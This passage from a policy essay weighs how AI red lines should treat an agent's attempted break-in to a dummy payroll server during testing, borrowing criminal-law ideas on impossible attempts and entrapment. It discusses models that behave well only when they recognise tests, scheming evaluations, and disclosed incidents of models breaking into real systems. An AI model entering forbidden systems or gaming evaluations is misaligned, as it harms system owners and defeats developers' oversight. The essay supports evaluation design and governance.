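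The American question about predisposition is more useful, and testers can answer it better than a court. A court could not observe what Jacobson would have done without the 26 months of letters, but testers can rerun the payroll scenario without the urgent deadline or the colleague who hints that nobody takes the rules seriously. If the agent still enters the server, the pressure does not explain its conduct. If it enters only under pressure, the testers have learnt roughly how much pressure is needed.

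Lord Nicholls's guide helps to judge how far a finding applies outside the test. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), paid participants rated 100 of the test scenarios, with five raters for each, and found them only moderately plausible on average. The researchers attribute this partly to the scenarios that deliberately attack the model. Some scenarios also escalate only if the model first shows weakness, much as an undercover officer might. Findings from such tests can still matter because, although it is exceptional for an officer to badger an addict, strangers can be expected to badger an agent that reads email from the public.

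Testers go too far when they supply the motive. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a range of experiments that starts with showing that a model is capable of bad behaviour, moves on to inducing it artificially, and becomes more realistic as researchers do less "spoon-feeding". If the testers had told the payroll agent to value the missing figure above every other rule, its entry would be a useful warning about the effects of that instruction, but it should not count as crossing a red line meant for the agent's own conduct.

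### An agent that could not do it for real

The dummy server may be much easier to enter than a real one. If the agent would fail against every real server, halting its deployment may not prevent any harm. The World Economic Forum's criterion that violations should amount to severe harm also counts against a red line that covers such an agent.

Criminal law does not excuse a burglar because his crowbar was too weak, and an AI agent that fails for lack of means may not lack them for long. Developers often replace models and give them new tools, so a disposition that is harmless today can become dangerous without changing. Causing real harm does not always take much skill. Anthropic reported that the models in the incidents it disclosed in July used basic methods and did not find or use any complex flaw.

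An agent's ability affects how urgently its developer should respond. The developer has time to retrain an agent that cannot open any real server, but must first remove the agent's access if it can open most of them. A red line could therefore apply to the attempt regardless of ability, while a separate test of ability determines how much of the agent's work has to stop.

### What penalties do to testing

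If an attempt in a test can stop a release, the developer has a reason not to find one. It could run fewer tests, or make the simulated targets so crude that it can dismiss any attempt as role-play. The rule could also favour models that behave well only when tested. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent that would all enter a forbidden payroll server if they thought it was real. Five of them always recognise tests and behave well in them. If testing catches 60% of the other 15, it removes nine versions and leaves 11. Five of those 11 behave well only when tested, so their share has risen from 25% to 45%.

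The number of bad versions has still fallen from 20 to 11, so the testing helped. The danger is greater if the developer retrains the versions that failed and repeats the same tests, because a version may pass by learning to recognise the tests, and a clean record then proves little. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) discusses tests that give a model what looks like a real opportunity for misconduct, such as copying itself to an independent server. The researchers thought that good conduct in such tests could be moderately strong evidence against scheming, but only under assumptions that they did not think anyone had yet satisfied.

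The best reply is that the penalty should fall mainly on developers that avoid testing or hide the results. A regulator could require a minimum number of realistic tests and have outsiders run some of them, so that developers would gain little by avoiding tests of their own. Anthropic said it approached the incidents it disclosed in July in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviews look for causes rather than culprits. It had searched its past runs and found break-ins that the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed. A company might be less willing to search so thoroughly if every discovery led to an automatic ban, but a finding must sometimes have consequences for the developer to count as crossing a red line.

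Excusing an attempt whenever the model writes that the setting is probably fake can also create a bad incentive, because training may then reward models for writing this whether or not they believe it.

### One bad run in thousands

A person who tries to pick even one pocket is a would-be thief, but a model might enter a forbidden server in one run out of 3,000 and behave in all the others. If a harmless model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of doing something that looks like an attempt, there is about a 99% chance that it will do so at least once in 5,000 runs. A rule that treats a single attempt as crossing a red line, regardless of the number of runs, would therefore penalise developers for testing more.

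However, rare misconduct can matter a lot when a model is widely used. An agent that misbehaves in 1 out of 10,000 payroll tasks and handles 200,000 a month will attempt misconduct about 20 times a month. A company can dismiss one dishonest clerk and keep the rest, but all the runs come from the same model. Anthropic found break-ins in only six runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Yet it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first saw signs that a model might have reached the internet.

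A drafter could deal with rare attempts by setting a maximum rate instead of counting single attempts. But one attempt in 3,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 540 and 1 in 120,000 (95% interval), so the developer should run more tests, including replays from just before the agent went wrong. If grave harm is possible, the developer should not give the agent access to live systems until those tests are done.

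### How much one attempt reveals

An invented example shows how much the agent's belief matters. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is disposed to misconduct, meaning that it would readily enter forbidden servers it took for real. In the test, a disposed model makes an attempt 60% of the time. A harmless model does so 10% of the time, mostly because it takes the setting for a game. The developer runs the test once, and the model makes an attempt:

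chance that the model is disposed = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 ÷ 0.125 = 24%

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be disposed to misconduct, and 30 of those would make an attempt. Another 95 attempts would come from the 950 harmless models. Most attempts would therefore come from harmless models, because there are so many more of them.

Now suppose that the testers exclude runs in which the model took the setting for a game, and that this reduces the harmless models' figure from 10% to 2%. Only 19 harmless models now make an attempt that counts:

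chance that the model is disposed = 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.019) ≈ 61%

The agent has done the same thing in both calculations, but in the second the testers have ruled out the most common innocent explanation. The improvement depends on excluding the right runs. Some disposed models may also think the setting is a game, so excluding those runs could remove some of their attempts. If the rate of attempts among disposed models fell from 60% to 40%, the answer would be about 51%.

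If the two runs were independent, a second attempt would raise the original 24% to about 65% and the 61% to about 98%. They would not be independent if a flaw in the scenario misled the model both times, so testers would learn more from a new scenario than from a repeat.

Whether a 24% chance that the model is disposed justifies a halt depends on how much damage each mistake would do. If releasing a disposed model would do ten times as much damage as holding back a harmless one, the developer should halt whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so 24% is enough. If it would do only twice as much damage, the threshold is one in three, and the developer should halt at 61% but not at 24%.

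### Four rules

Someone drafting a red line has at least four options for handling an attempt on a dummy server by an agent that seems to have thought the server was real.

| Rule | Response to the payroll attempt | Purpose it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Count it fully | The same halt as for breaking into a live payroll server | Preventing grave harm |
| Count it at a reduced grade | A lighter fixed response, such as cutting off the agent's access to finance systems | Restricting the agent in proportion to the danger |
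| Treat it as a trigger for investigation | A compulsory inquiry, with a halt if the findings justify one | Warning, and finding out what the agent believed |
| Ignore it | None | Reserving blame for real harm, and keeping testing free of penalties |

People have seldom argued for these rules in exactly this form, but each has supporters in law or AI policy. Glanville Williams and the Law Commission both thought that impossibility should make no difference to guilt, which implies that the attempt should count fully. The World Economic Forum's criterion that a red line should apply consistently across contexts also supports full counting. This rule leaves the developer the least room for argument, but it works badly when there is poor evidence of what the model believed. In the invented example, it would halt about three harmless models for every one disposed to misconduct.

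Model Penal Code section 5.05(2) allows a reduced grade when neither the conduct nor the actor presents enough danger to justify the usual one, and Yeager describes failure as a partial excuse. Lord Fraser viewed entrapment as mitigation, which suggests a reduced grade for an agent that gave in only under heavy pressure. A reduced grade suits cases where the facts are clear and the danger is limited, but it is a poor way to deal with doubt about what the model believed. If there is a 24% chance that a model is disposed to misconduct, a quarter of the usual response would be too harsh if the model is harmless and too weak if it is not.

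Support for investigation comes mostly from people who test models. AISI's researchers regard simulated misconduct as important evidence, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already treats one kind of propensity as a reason to review the company's safeguards. Anthropic carried out an investigation in July, when it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and identified all three incidents the next day. It told its testing partner and the affected organisations three days later and began arranging an outside review. These incidents involved real systems, but the same procedure would suit a simulated attempt.

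A rule that requires an investigation is also the easiest to weaken. If the developer investigates itself, with no deadline and no standard for the outcome, it has promised only what careful developers already do. To work as a red line, the rule would need to require an automatic suspension during the investigation and give someone outside the company access to the transcripts.

Viscount Dilhorne's view that belief cannot turn lawful conduct into a crime and Yeager's view of blame both support ignoring an attempt in a simulation. SB 53 comes close to doing this for one kind of misconduct, because it does not require developers to report deception that a test was designed to elicit. Ignoring attempts makes sense for deciding who should answer for harm, but little sense for preventing it, because the developer would disregard some of the safest evidence it can get.

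A drafter can also combine the rules. An attempt on a dummy server would start an investigation and suspend the agent's access to real servers of that kind. The developer would count the attempt fully if the agent probably thought the server was real and did the same in a new scenario without the pressure. It would apply a reduced grade if the agent acted only under pressure that ordinary use is unlikely to produce. If the testers had told the agent that everything was a game and had not forbidden it to enter the server, the investigation could end there.
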